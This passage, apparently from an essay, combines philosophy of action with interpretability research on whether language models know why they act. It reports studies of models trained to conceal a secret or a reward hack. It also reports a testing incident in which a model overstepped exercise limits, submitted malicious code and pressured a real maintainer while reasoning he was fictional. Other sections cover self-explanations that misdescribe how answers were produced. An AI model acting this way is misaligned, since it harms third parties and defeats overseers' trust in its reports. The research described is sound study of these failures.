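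Another test concerned whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. The conversation alone could not settle this, so Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise does not treat reconstruction as proof of faithfulness and evaluates each claim in a description separately.

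Researchers can still use the descriptions to find things that are otherwise hard to detect. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. By describing how the activations differed from those of the original model, they recovered the word in most cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with the autoencoder could discover the behavior without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do.

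In both studies the researchers knew the right answer and could check the descriptions against it. They would have no such answer for a commercial model that may have an aim nobody planted. Šekrst and Geld point out that the advice to verify by other means is hardest to follow in these cases. A suspicious description is a good reason to investigate a model, but researchers have little reason to trust a model just because its description is reassuring.

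### Whether the knowledge is ours or the machine's

Once someone has confirmed that a description is accurate, people know something about why the model produced its output, but the model doesn't gain that knowledge. The verbaliser is a separate network that describes an activation after the model has computed it, and the model never receives the description. Researchers could add the description to the model's next prompt, and the model could then repeat it, but it would be relying on outside information, like a patient who reads a radiologist's report.

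Researchers can likewise use an attribution graph to trace how a model adds two numbers, regardless of what the model writes when they ask how it did the sum.

The verbaliser does, however, begin as a copy of the model it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think models have some latent ability to put their own activations into words. If so, the original might be able to report on itself without help. But the copy wrote nonsense until it had special training, so its later success is weak evidence of what the original can do. Finding out requires experiments on the original, such as planting a concept in its activations and asking whether it notices anything.

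Readers of the descriptions don't automatically gain knowledge either. Someone who believes a description because it is fluent would also believe a false one that was equally fluent. The team that investigated the Russian replies had a promising guess about the cause, but didn't know it until they found the faulty training data.

### Whether people can understand everything that matters

Labelling features and describing activations in English both assume that people can understand the concepts a network uses, which may not always be true. Some concepts that the network has and the person studying it lacks may only be unfamiliar, and a good explanation could teach them, as schools teach children about negative numbers. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible for any human to grasp. If a network's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, the search for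 explanations that people can understand will fail.

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this won't happen. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided its knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only most of what is important. People may take as long as they need and may use notes, computers and the best explanations available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak one.

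To refute the strong form, someone would have to find a concept that matters to a network's behaviour and that nobody could ever understand. Interventions like the Texas swap can show that a pattern of activations matters. Showing that nobody could ever understand a concept is much harder, because failing to understand it shows only that nobody has yet found the right explanation. The graphs gave no satisfying insight for three quarters of prompts, but the tools had known gaps, so this does not refute the strong form. Lindsey and colleagues also concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe Claude's mechanisms faithfully. If researchers with better tools keep reaching the same conclusion, that would be a reason to doubt the principle, but it would not disprove it.

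A mathematical proof might settle the matter more firmly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation people can understand should be fairly short. Its length should grow more slowly than the network's number of parameters and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. By this standard, someone could refute the strong form by proving that every accurate explanation of some important behaviour must grow at least as fast as the network. Refuting the weak form would also require showing that such cases make up most of what matters, and nobody has settled how to measure that.

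Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of an explanatory complexity class to future work. Until someone defines the term, a defender of the principle can answer any counterexample by saying that the network belongs to a higher class than ours. The principle therefore does not yet meet the standard of falsifiability that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for explanations of networks.

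## What it is to act for a reason and to know that reason

Someone with a complete account of a network's circuits would know what caused an output, but might still wonder whether the system had acted for a reason and whether it knew that reason. Philosophers have long asked the same questions about people, and most of the current debate goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

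In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe asked what separates people's intentional actions from their other bodily movements. She answered that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the person's reason. A man who jumps when a door slams can tell us what made him jump, but he had no aim in jumping.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out Anscombe's best-known example. A man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house. Asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside, which he thinks will bring world peace. Each answer gives the aim of the step before it and redescribes the same act. If he had answered one of the questions with "I was not aware I was doing that", he would not have been doing that thing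 intentionally. The same act can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. I have to look to find out what someone else is writing on a blackboard, but I know what I am writing without looking, just as I know that my legs are crossed.

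She compared this knowledge to a shopping list. Suppose a man has "butter" on his list and comes home with margarine. The mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list would not correct it. If a detective had followed him round the shop and written down "butter", the mistake would be in the detective's notes. An agent's idea of what he is doing is like the shopper's list because it guides the act instead of recording it.

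Critics doubt that agents always have this knowledge. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may not know whether the tenth copy is coming through, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. The encyclopedia adds two objections to the argument from "I was not aware". People say this when they had completely failed to notice something, so the argument shows only that an agent can't be wholly unaware of what he is doing. And a person who is asked "Why are you pumping water?" learns from the question that he is pumping water, so his answer is poor evidence of what he knew before he was asked.

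### Why an operative reason must be a cause

We can't tell from Anscombe's question alone which answer is true. Davidson took up this problem in 1963, arguing that we explain an act by giving both a desire for some end and a belief that the act will help achieve it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one.

Suppose Larry also likes cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. This desire and belief make the visit just as sensible as the first pair does, but Larry did not go for the soda. According to Davidson, we can explain the difference only by saying that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not.

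Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but the desire to signal a turn is not independent of intentionally signalling one, since nobody counts as doing so intentionally unless they want to. Davidson replied that this confuses events with our descriptions of them. We call a burn "sunburn" only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

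Others accept that Larry went for the haircut but explain the difference without causes. On their view, Mary eats asparagus for her health if she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but would not have eaten it if it had been unhealthy. They hold that such facts depend on her purpose, not on a causal link between her mental states and her movements. Both sides expect the same results if someone changes the taste or the health benefits and watches what Mary does, so the dispute matters less to an experimenter than to a philosopher. The test can fail when either reason would have been enough on its own, as with Sara's income and birthplace in the loan example.

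### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself found a case in which a desire and a belief cause the right movement, yet the person doesn't act for a reason. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought might, in Davidson's words, "so unnerve him as to cause him to loosen his hold". His desire and belief would then have caused his hands to open by making him panic, without his ever choosing to let go.

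Davidson doubted that anyone could define intentional action in terms of causes without running into such cases. Philosophers have proposed several repairs:

- The intention must be the immediate cause of the movement, with nothing like panic in between.
- The mental state must go on guiding the movement while it happens, as Harry Frankfurt suggested.
- The movement must be sensitive to information about what the aim requires. A climber who meant to let go would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if he noticed a safety latch on his hip.

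No repair to the causal theory has won general agreement. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks philosophers should abandon the theory and define action by control instead. For the study of machines, sensitivity is the most useful of these ideas, because experimenters can change the circumstances and see whether the behavior responds.

### Justifying reasons, operative reasons and mechanisms

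A justifying reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. An operative reason is the consideration for which the agent in fact acted. The two are often the same, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses Shakespeare's *Othello* as an example in which they differ. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she was unfaithful. She was faithful, so his operative reason was false, and nothing justified the murder. Othello's jealousy might also explain the killing, but he did not treat it as a point in favour of killing her, so it was not the reason for which he acted.

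People can also have a justifying reason and ignore it. A doctor may prescribe the right drug because its maker paid for her holiday. If a colleague asks, she can list the drug's clinical advantages, and every item may be true.

A physiologist could describe in detail the nerve signals and muscle contractions that carried out Othello's act, and it would still be true that he acted because he believed Iago. The mechanism is how the belief had its effect. An attribution graph of a language model also describes a mechanism. It is evidence about an operative reason only if someone can show that part of the mechanism represents a consideration and that the output depends on that part. Researchers came close to showing this for a single step when they replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with one of California.

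### A thermostat, a chess program, a sleepwalker and a booked flight

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 19 degrees. The cold is a justifying reason for heating the room, and it causes the thermostat to switch. The thermostat also responds to changes, since it switches off when the room warms up. But it responds to one quantity in one way, and nothing in it relates the heating to an aim. The person who installed it had an aim, such as keeping the people in the room comfortable.

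A traditional chess program comes closer. It tries out moves and replies, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best one. If it moves its queen because every other move loses a rook, an engineer can confirm this by removing the threat to the rook and running the program again. The program weighs alternatives against a goal, and its choice depends on the position. But it can't answer Anscombe's question unless someone has programmed it to print its calculations.

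The sleepwalker gets out of bed, walks round a chair and unlocks the front door. Her movements respond to obstacles, so they seem to have the guidance that the climber's hands lacked. If her husband asks in the morning why she unlocked the door, she can only say that she didn't know she had. By Anscombe's standard, she did not unlock it intentionally. By Davidson's standard, it is unclear whether she did, because nobody knows whether a desire and a belief led her to do it. People can evidently guide their movements without knowing what they are doing, and a machine might do the same.

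Suppose a user asks a language model to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon that lands before noon. The model can do this because ordinary code runs it repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. The model searches, compares the results, books a flight for €84 and writes, "I chose this one because it was the cheapest that arrived in time."

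If the €84 flight was the cheapest, its price is a justifying reason for booking it. The price may not be the model's operative reason, because the flight was also first on the list. Someone could test this by shuffling the list and changing the prices. If the model keeps booking the cheapest flight wherever it appears, the price was probably operative. If it keeps booking whichever flight comes first, the position was probably operative, even though the model gave the price as its reason.

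A case like the climber's can arise here too. Suppose the user describes her wishes at such length that the harness runs out of room, drops the model's answer and books the first flight by default. Her wishes caused the booking, and it may be exactly what she wanted, but no part of the system compared the flights with her wishes.

Unlike the other three cases, the model easily answers "Why?", at whatever length the user likes. Anscombe's test works because a person who answers this way normally had the aim in mind while acting. We can't assume this of a language model, which computes its answer after the booking, in the same way as it computes any other text.

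### Whether a machine can have reasons at all

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is literally true of machines. Daniel Dennett took the most generous view. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its maker intended, as when we set an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, which Zerilli borrowed for parole scores, we predict from the beliefs and desires we attribute to the thing. Zerilli did not claim that such beliefs are real. Dennett held that a thing is a believer if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and that there is nothing more to being one. He thought that thermostats and people differ only by degree, in how much of their behaviour would be harder to predict in another way.

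Daniel Dennett once heard a designer of chess programs complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful to anyone playing against the program, but no line of its code contained that instruction or anything like it. The early queen moves were a by-product of other rules. Dennett thought the program could still have the belief. Philosophers who follow Jerry Fodor hold that a belief is a representation inside the agent that causes its actions, so on their view the program had no such belief.

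Ned Block argued that understanding depends on a system's internal workings by imagining a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but most people agree that it would understand nothing. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that for conversations of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would need $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ entries, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. No one will ever meet such a machine, so good conversation is decent evidence of something more than a table. Block's point about what it means to have beliefs still holds, because the table would have none, however well we could predict its replies by assuming that it did.

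There is now some evidence that language models have internal states of the kind Fodor's side asks for. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave three open models false claims. In one prompt, for example, they attributed to an encyclopedia the claim that the capital of France is New York, then asked what the capital was. The models wrote out some reasoning and gave a final answer.

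Meanwhile the researchers measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" figured in the activations. They copied an activation into a second run of the same model, in the place of a word it had to describe. If the resulting text mentioned Paris, the activation scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The dominance of a belief $b$ during a piece of reasoning $g$ is the average of these scores over all $L$ layers and all $|g|$ tokens:

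$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

Here $h_i^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $i$, and $\psi$ is its score. The true answer is ahead when its dominance minus that of the false answer is positive. For Google's Gemma, the median difference was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim and 0.34 when it only mentioned the false answer in passing ("New York is a city"). It fell to −0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it came from Encyclopedia Britannica. Meta's Llama shifted in the same direction, but the true answer stayed ahead. When the researchers strengthened one of the two representations, the final answer matched it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

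These states respond to evidence, and the last experiment shows that they affect what the model does. It is less clear whether they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief by its role in guiding the response and say that the model need not hold it to be true. An actor who has to say "New York" on stage has the words in mind without believing them, and a model that gives the user the answer she seems to want may be in a similar position. The experiments on Paris and New York also concerned answers to questions, so they reveal little about whether models have aims.

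John Searle denied that running a program could ever be enough for understanding. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. The answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer that handles symbols by rule doesn't understand them either, and he later held that understanding requires the causal powers of biological neurons. On this view, the language model doesn't understand what a flight is, so it can't book one for a reason, and it is the user who books the flight, using the model as a complicated tool.

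Choi replies that a finite rulebook can't list the answer to every sum a Chinese speaker might ask about, so it must contain general methods, and that a system whose fixed methods cover endlessly many cases knows its subject. This is a reasonable account of knowing arithmetic. It doesn't refute Searle on action, because Choi leaves to later work how the symbols come to be about anything, and because a room can multiply correctly without wanting anything.

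Much of the disagreement is about when to apply the words "belief" and "act", and experiments are unlikely to settle it. But experiments can show which considerations a system represents, which of those its output depends on, and whether the reasons it states are among the ones its output depends on. These findings matter to the person who wanted a cheap flight, whether or not Searle is right.

### A judgement that did not stop the act

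A recent security incident shows how much a model's stated judgement can differ from its actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

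Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then tested whether that mistake explained the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, models write summaries of their progress and continue from those. They took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They started two kinds of run from each version. In one, the model continued the task in a simulation that could not reach the internet. In the other, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

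With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

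If Mythos 5 had attacked because it took the maintainer for a fictional character, good evidence that he was real should have stopped it, just as bad news about asparagus should stop Mary. The evidence changed what the model said but not what it did, so the supposed fiction looks more like a justification the model offered than the reason it acted on. Järviniemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the quality of its arguments. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that he wasn't real. One inferred that he must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect, without having had access to the details of the training, that it rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion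 let them finish the task.

Mythos 5 gave its answer in one run and attacked in another. This differs from weakness of will, in which a person acts against a better judgement that they make while acting. A direct question about harm may prompt a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made, much as the man at the pump learns from the question what he is doing. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In a further experiment, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step of the task. It said more and more often that he was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. Its stated judgement may therefore have changed to fit the attack, at least some of the time.

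The replays are limited as evidence because they all took place in simulations, which some models suspected, and because the researchers had to rely on the models' answers and chains of thought, which it is unclear how to verify. The replays still show that asking a model whether an action would be wrong is a poor way to predict whether the model will take that action.

### What it takes to know why one acts

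We can now say what a machine, or a person, would have to do to know its own reasons. An agent knows why it did something if it meets three conditions:

1. It had an operative reason. Some state of the agent represented a consideration, and that state caused the act and guided it, so that the act would have changed with the consideration.
2. When someone asks, the agent gives that consideration as its reason.
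3. The answer is grounded, which means that it depends causally on the state or process that guided the act. If a different consideration had done the guiding, the agent would have given a different answer.

The climber fails the first condition, because his thought caused his hands to open but did not guide them. The sleepwalker fails the second. Othello can meet all three, because a person can know why he did something even if nothing justified it.

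The third condition rules out lucky guesses. Suppose the language model did choose the Lisbon flight by price, but says so only because people who book flights usually mention the price. Its answer is true, but it would have given the same answer if it had taken the first flight on the list. Researchers could test for this by making price decide one booking and list position decide another, while keeping the flight, its price and the visible text the same in both. A model that answers "because it was the cheapest" both times does not know why it booked the flight, even though it is right once.

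Anscombe would ask for more than the three conditions. A woman who works out from her bank statements that she shops when she is lonely has learned something true about her reasons, and her conclusion depends on those reasons, but a friend with the same statements could have reached it too. Wiland (2015) writes in *Reasons for action* that people who act for a reason typically know it in a "distinctively first-personal way". This is a form of privileged access, and it needs a separate test, in which an outside observer gets the same evidence as the agent and tries to identify the reason as well as the agent can. The three conditions don't require privileged access because people sometimes discover their reasons by looking back at their own behaviour, and we don't usually deny that they then know them.

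The definition also does not require consciousness. A chess program that printed the calculation behind each move could meet it for chess moves, and some readers will think that makes the definition too easy to meet. Anyone who agrees with Searle can treat the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and on his view, too, a system that fails them doesn't know its reasons. In practice, the first condition is the hardest to check, because researchers have to establish the operative reason without relying on the model's own explanation. One way is to plant a reason themselves and see whether the model's explanation includes it.

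## When the reason a model gives is not what produced its answer

People often explain their own choices confidently and get the causes wrong. Psychologists have experimental evidence of this, and their methods are a good guide to testing a model's self-explanations, which are the accounts it gives in words of its own output.

### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment presented as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

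In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs and then named a detergent. Those whose pairs included "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, seeing the cue doubled the average share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

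Philosophers and psychologists call this confabulation. A person who confabulates presents an account of her own behaviour as a report, but the account does not come from what caused the behaviour. Bortolotti points out that confabulation differs from lying because the person believes what she says.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, using ideas they share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, someone who never made the choice should explain it the same way. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, rated the woman on four qualities, and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Other people,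 who never saw the file, estimated how facts of this kind would influence their judgement of someone.

The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
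| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew very well what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' estimates were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

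These experiments don't show that people never know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The detergent result is also weaker than it seems. If 10% of students would have given the expected word anyway, about half of those who gave it may not have needed the cue, and "my mother uses Tide" could be their real reason. Other psychologists later criticised the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them.

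### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose route from Dallas to Austin they had traced. They asked it to add 36 and 59 and used an attribution graph to follow the features that led to its answer. The model used two paths at once. On one, features for rough sizes led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for the last digits, 6 and 9, led to a feature for sums that end in 5. Claude answered 95, which is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

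The model has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which works like a line in a memorised addition table and gives a final 5. This feature was also active in some surprising places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal dates from about 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed the year to 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does.

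The researchers then put the same sum to Claude in a conversation and asked for a one-word answer, so that it could not write out any working. It answered 95, and the graph contained the same features as before. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph showed no carrying step, but these graphs leave out much of what a model computes, so such a step might have gone unnoticed.

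Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of sums, most of them presumably about carrying, and the model learned to produce similar text. For the sums themselves, training favoured whatever weights led to the right digits. Nothing in this process compares the explanation with the method the weights carry out, so a model can become good at adding and at explaining addition even if its explanations have little to do with how it adds.

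This diagnosis fits what we know about training, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test it. One test would be to train a model on textbooks that teach some other method of adding. If the diagnosis is right, the model should describe the textbook method, whatever method its circuits use.

Claude's answer also fails the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed, because anyone who knew only that Claude had added 36 and 59 would have guessed that it carried the one.

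### Whether an explanation has to trace the cause

Some philosophers would deny that anything went wrong here. When we ask people for their reasons, we usually want to know what supports their conclusion. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019), in *Confabulating Reasons*, argues that even confabulations are mostly arguments that people offer to justify their attitudes, rather than accounts of their own psychology. Claude's reply works as a justification because anyone who doubts that the answer is 95 can follow the steps and check. Similarly, a pupil who sees the answer at a glance might write out the carrying in an exam, and her teacher would not accuse her of making it up.

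Sandis, in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, makes a related objection to the psychologists. He argues that people are often right about the considerations they acted on, even if they are largely unaware of why they take themselves to have those reasons. Suppose a shopper chose the pair of stockings on the right because it seemed to have the finest knit, and it seemed that way because of its position. The knit was then her operative reason, though a mistaken one, just as Desdemona's supposed infidelity was Othello's. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking experiment because they look for the wrong target.

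*Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* takes the opposite view, that the shoppers in general had no such reason because the stockings were all the same. But identical stockings don't rule out such a reason, since people can think they see a difference that isn't there. If a shopper thought about the knit before she chose, Sandis is right about her, but if she first thought about it after the interviewer's question, she confabulated. The interviewers asked for reasons only after each choice, so their results fit both possibilities.

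But a sincere and sensible reason can still hide the most important cause. *Confabulation* gives the example of a hiring panel member who recommends Tim over Arya, saying that Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience. Arya is actually just as confident and experienced, and his preference comes from negative associations with her ethnicity and appearance. Confidence and experience are good reasons to hire someone, but they can't explain why he preferred Tim. Citing them makes his bias harder for the panel to detect.

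Claude's case is simpler, because the researchers asked how Claude had got 95, not why it was correct. Claude answered in the past tense, as if reporting what it had done. "I estimated that the sum was a little over 90 and worked out that it ended in 5" would have been short, easy to follow and much closer to the truth, and the researchers didn't need any detail about weights and activations. The philosophers are right that a justification needn't describe the process behind a conclusion, and that Claude gave a good one, but the critics are right that it didn't answer the researchers' question.

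The difference could matter to anyone who wants to know where the model is likely to make mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 + 59, but she can't make that mistake on 32 + 47, which has nothing to carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit could be wrong by ten on either sum if its estimate were far enough off.

### Scoring explanations by the predictions they allow

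Researchers can rarely trace a model's computation as they did for this sum, so many ask the more practical question of whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Behavioural faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes how the system behaves on related inputs. Researchers measure it with simulatability, which is how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers first proposed simulatability as a measure of what people can predict, and later used other models in place of people.

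Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score with the following procedure:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a certain employee is likely to leave her job soon, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same set of data, usually one that differs in one or two details. They call it a counterfactual.
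3. Another model, the predictor, reads the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the similar case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar case, and the researchers check both predictions.

If $\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

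$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

The denominator is the largest improvement that was possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a predictor gets 140 of 200 cases right without explanations and 158 right with them. Its accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, so

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.79 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.30.$$

The explanations reduced mistakes by 30%, from 60 to 42. This is a net figure, so the predictor may have corrected 25 wrong predictions and spoiled 7 right ones. A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative score would mean that the explanations caused more mistakes than they corrected.

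In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business, income and ethics. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37% when averaged across five predictors. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a score of about 35%. Larger models did not always explain themselves better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, scored highest, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%.

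Scores varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on the dilemmas, so the predictors would have done better to ignore the explanations it gave for its choices.

The score also depends on which predictor reads the explanation. The three weaker predictors gained 11 or 12 percentage points in accuracy, while the two stronger ones, which were better at predicting without help, gained only about five. The predictors also tended to predict a new answer whenever a detail changed. When the model's answer had stayed the same, one of them wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. So the explanations helped partly by correcting this tendency.

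### When explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading it. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. These figures may overstate the harm, because the predictors might have got some of the same cases wrong without any explanation.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes failed. The car could carry on into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing the road on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that both options would kill four people and that swerving would deliberately direct the car at pedestrians. The researchers then swapped the sexes and changed nothing else. A reader who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to choose the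 barrier again, but it chose to swerve, so its choice killed the men in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle against actively causing harm and reversed its choice in the same way.

The defence that explanations are meant to justify choices doesn't help much here. *Authoring choices and constructing the self* describes the philosopher Richard Moran's view that people who give what they take to be their best reasons gain a distinctively first-personal kind of self-knowledge, as authors of their own attitudes. But we expect someone who authors a principle to apply it to the next case too. GPT-5.2 explained its choice entirely in terms of moral considerations, with no claim about its inner workings, and its next choice went against that explanation.

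Each model answered each question only once, and models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so chance could account for a single reversal. Chance is less likely to account for two models reversing in the same direction, but the researchers picked this example out of thousands.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted from 1994 US census data that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation gave her executive job as the main reason and mentioned neither race nor marital status. Yet the model predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman whose description was otherwise the same. Because both details changed together, we can't tell whether race, marital status or both affected the prediction.

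The wider results from the income questions don't support the suspicion that models hide their prejudices. Changes in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts. They also warn that a good average score is no guarantee when a single failure could be serious, and that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

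### What people gain from reading them

All five predictors in these tests were models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants read a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", which was GPT-4, a model from 2023. They then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. The follow-up might differ by one word, such as asking about a sports car instead of a car in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?"

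The explanations raised the participants' accuracy at predicting the model only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. This was a small study of an old model, and looking at each question a second time may also have made people more confident. Even so, the result should worry anyone who hopes that explanations will help users decide when to trust a model.

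Judging from the participants' notes, explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned an American programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible children, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would describe police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth found that such details could lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

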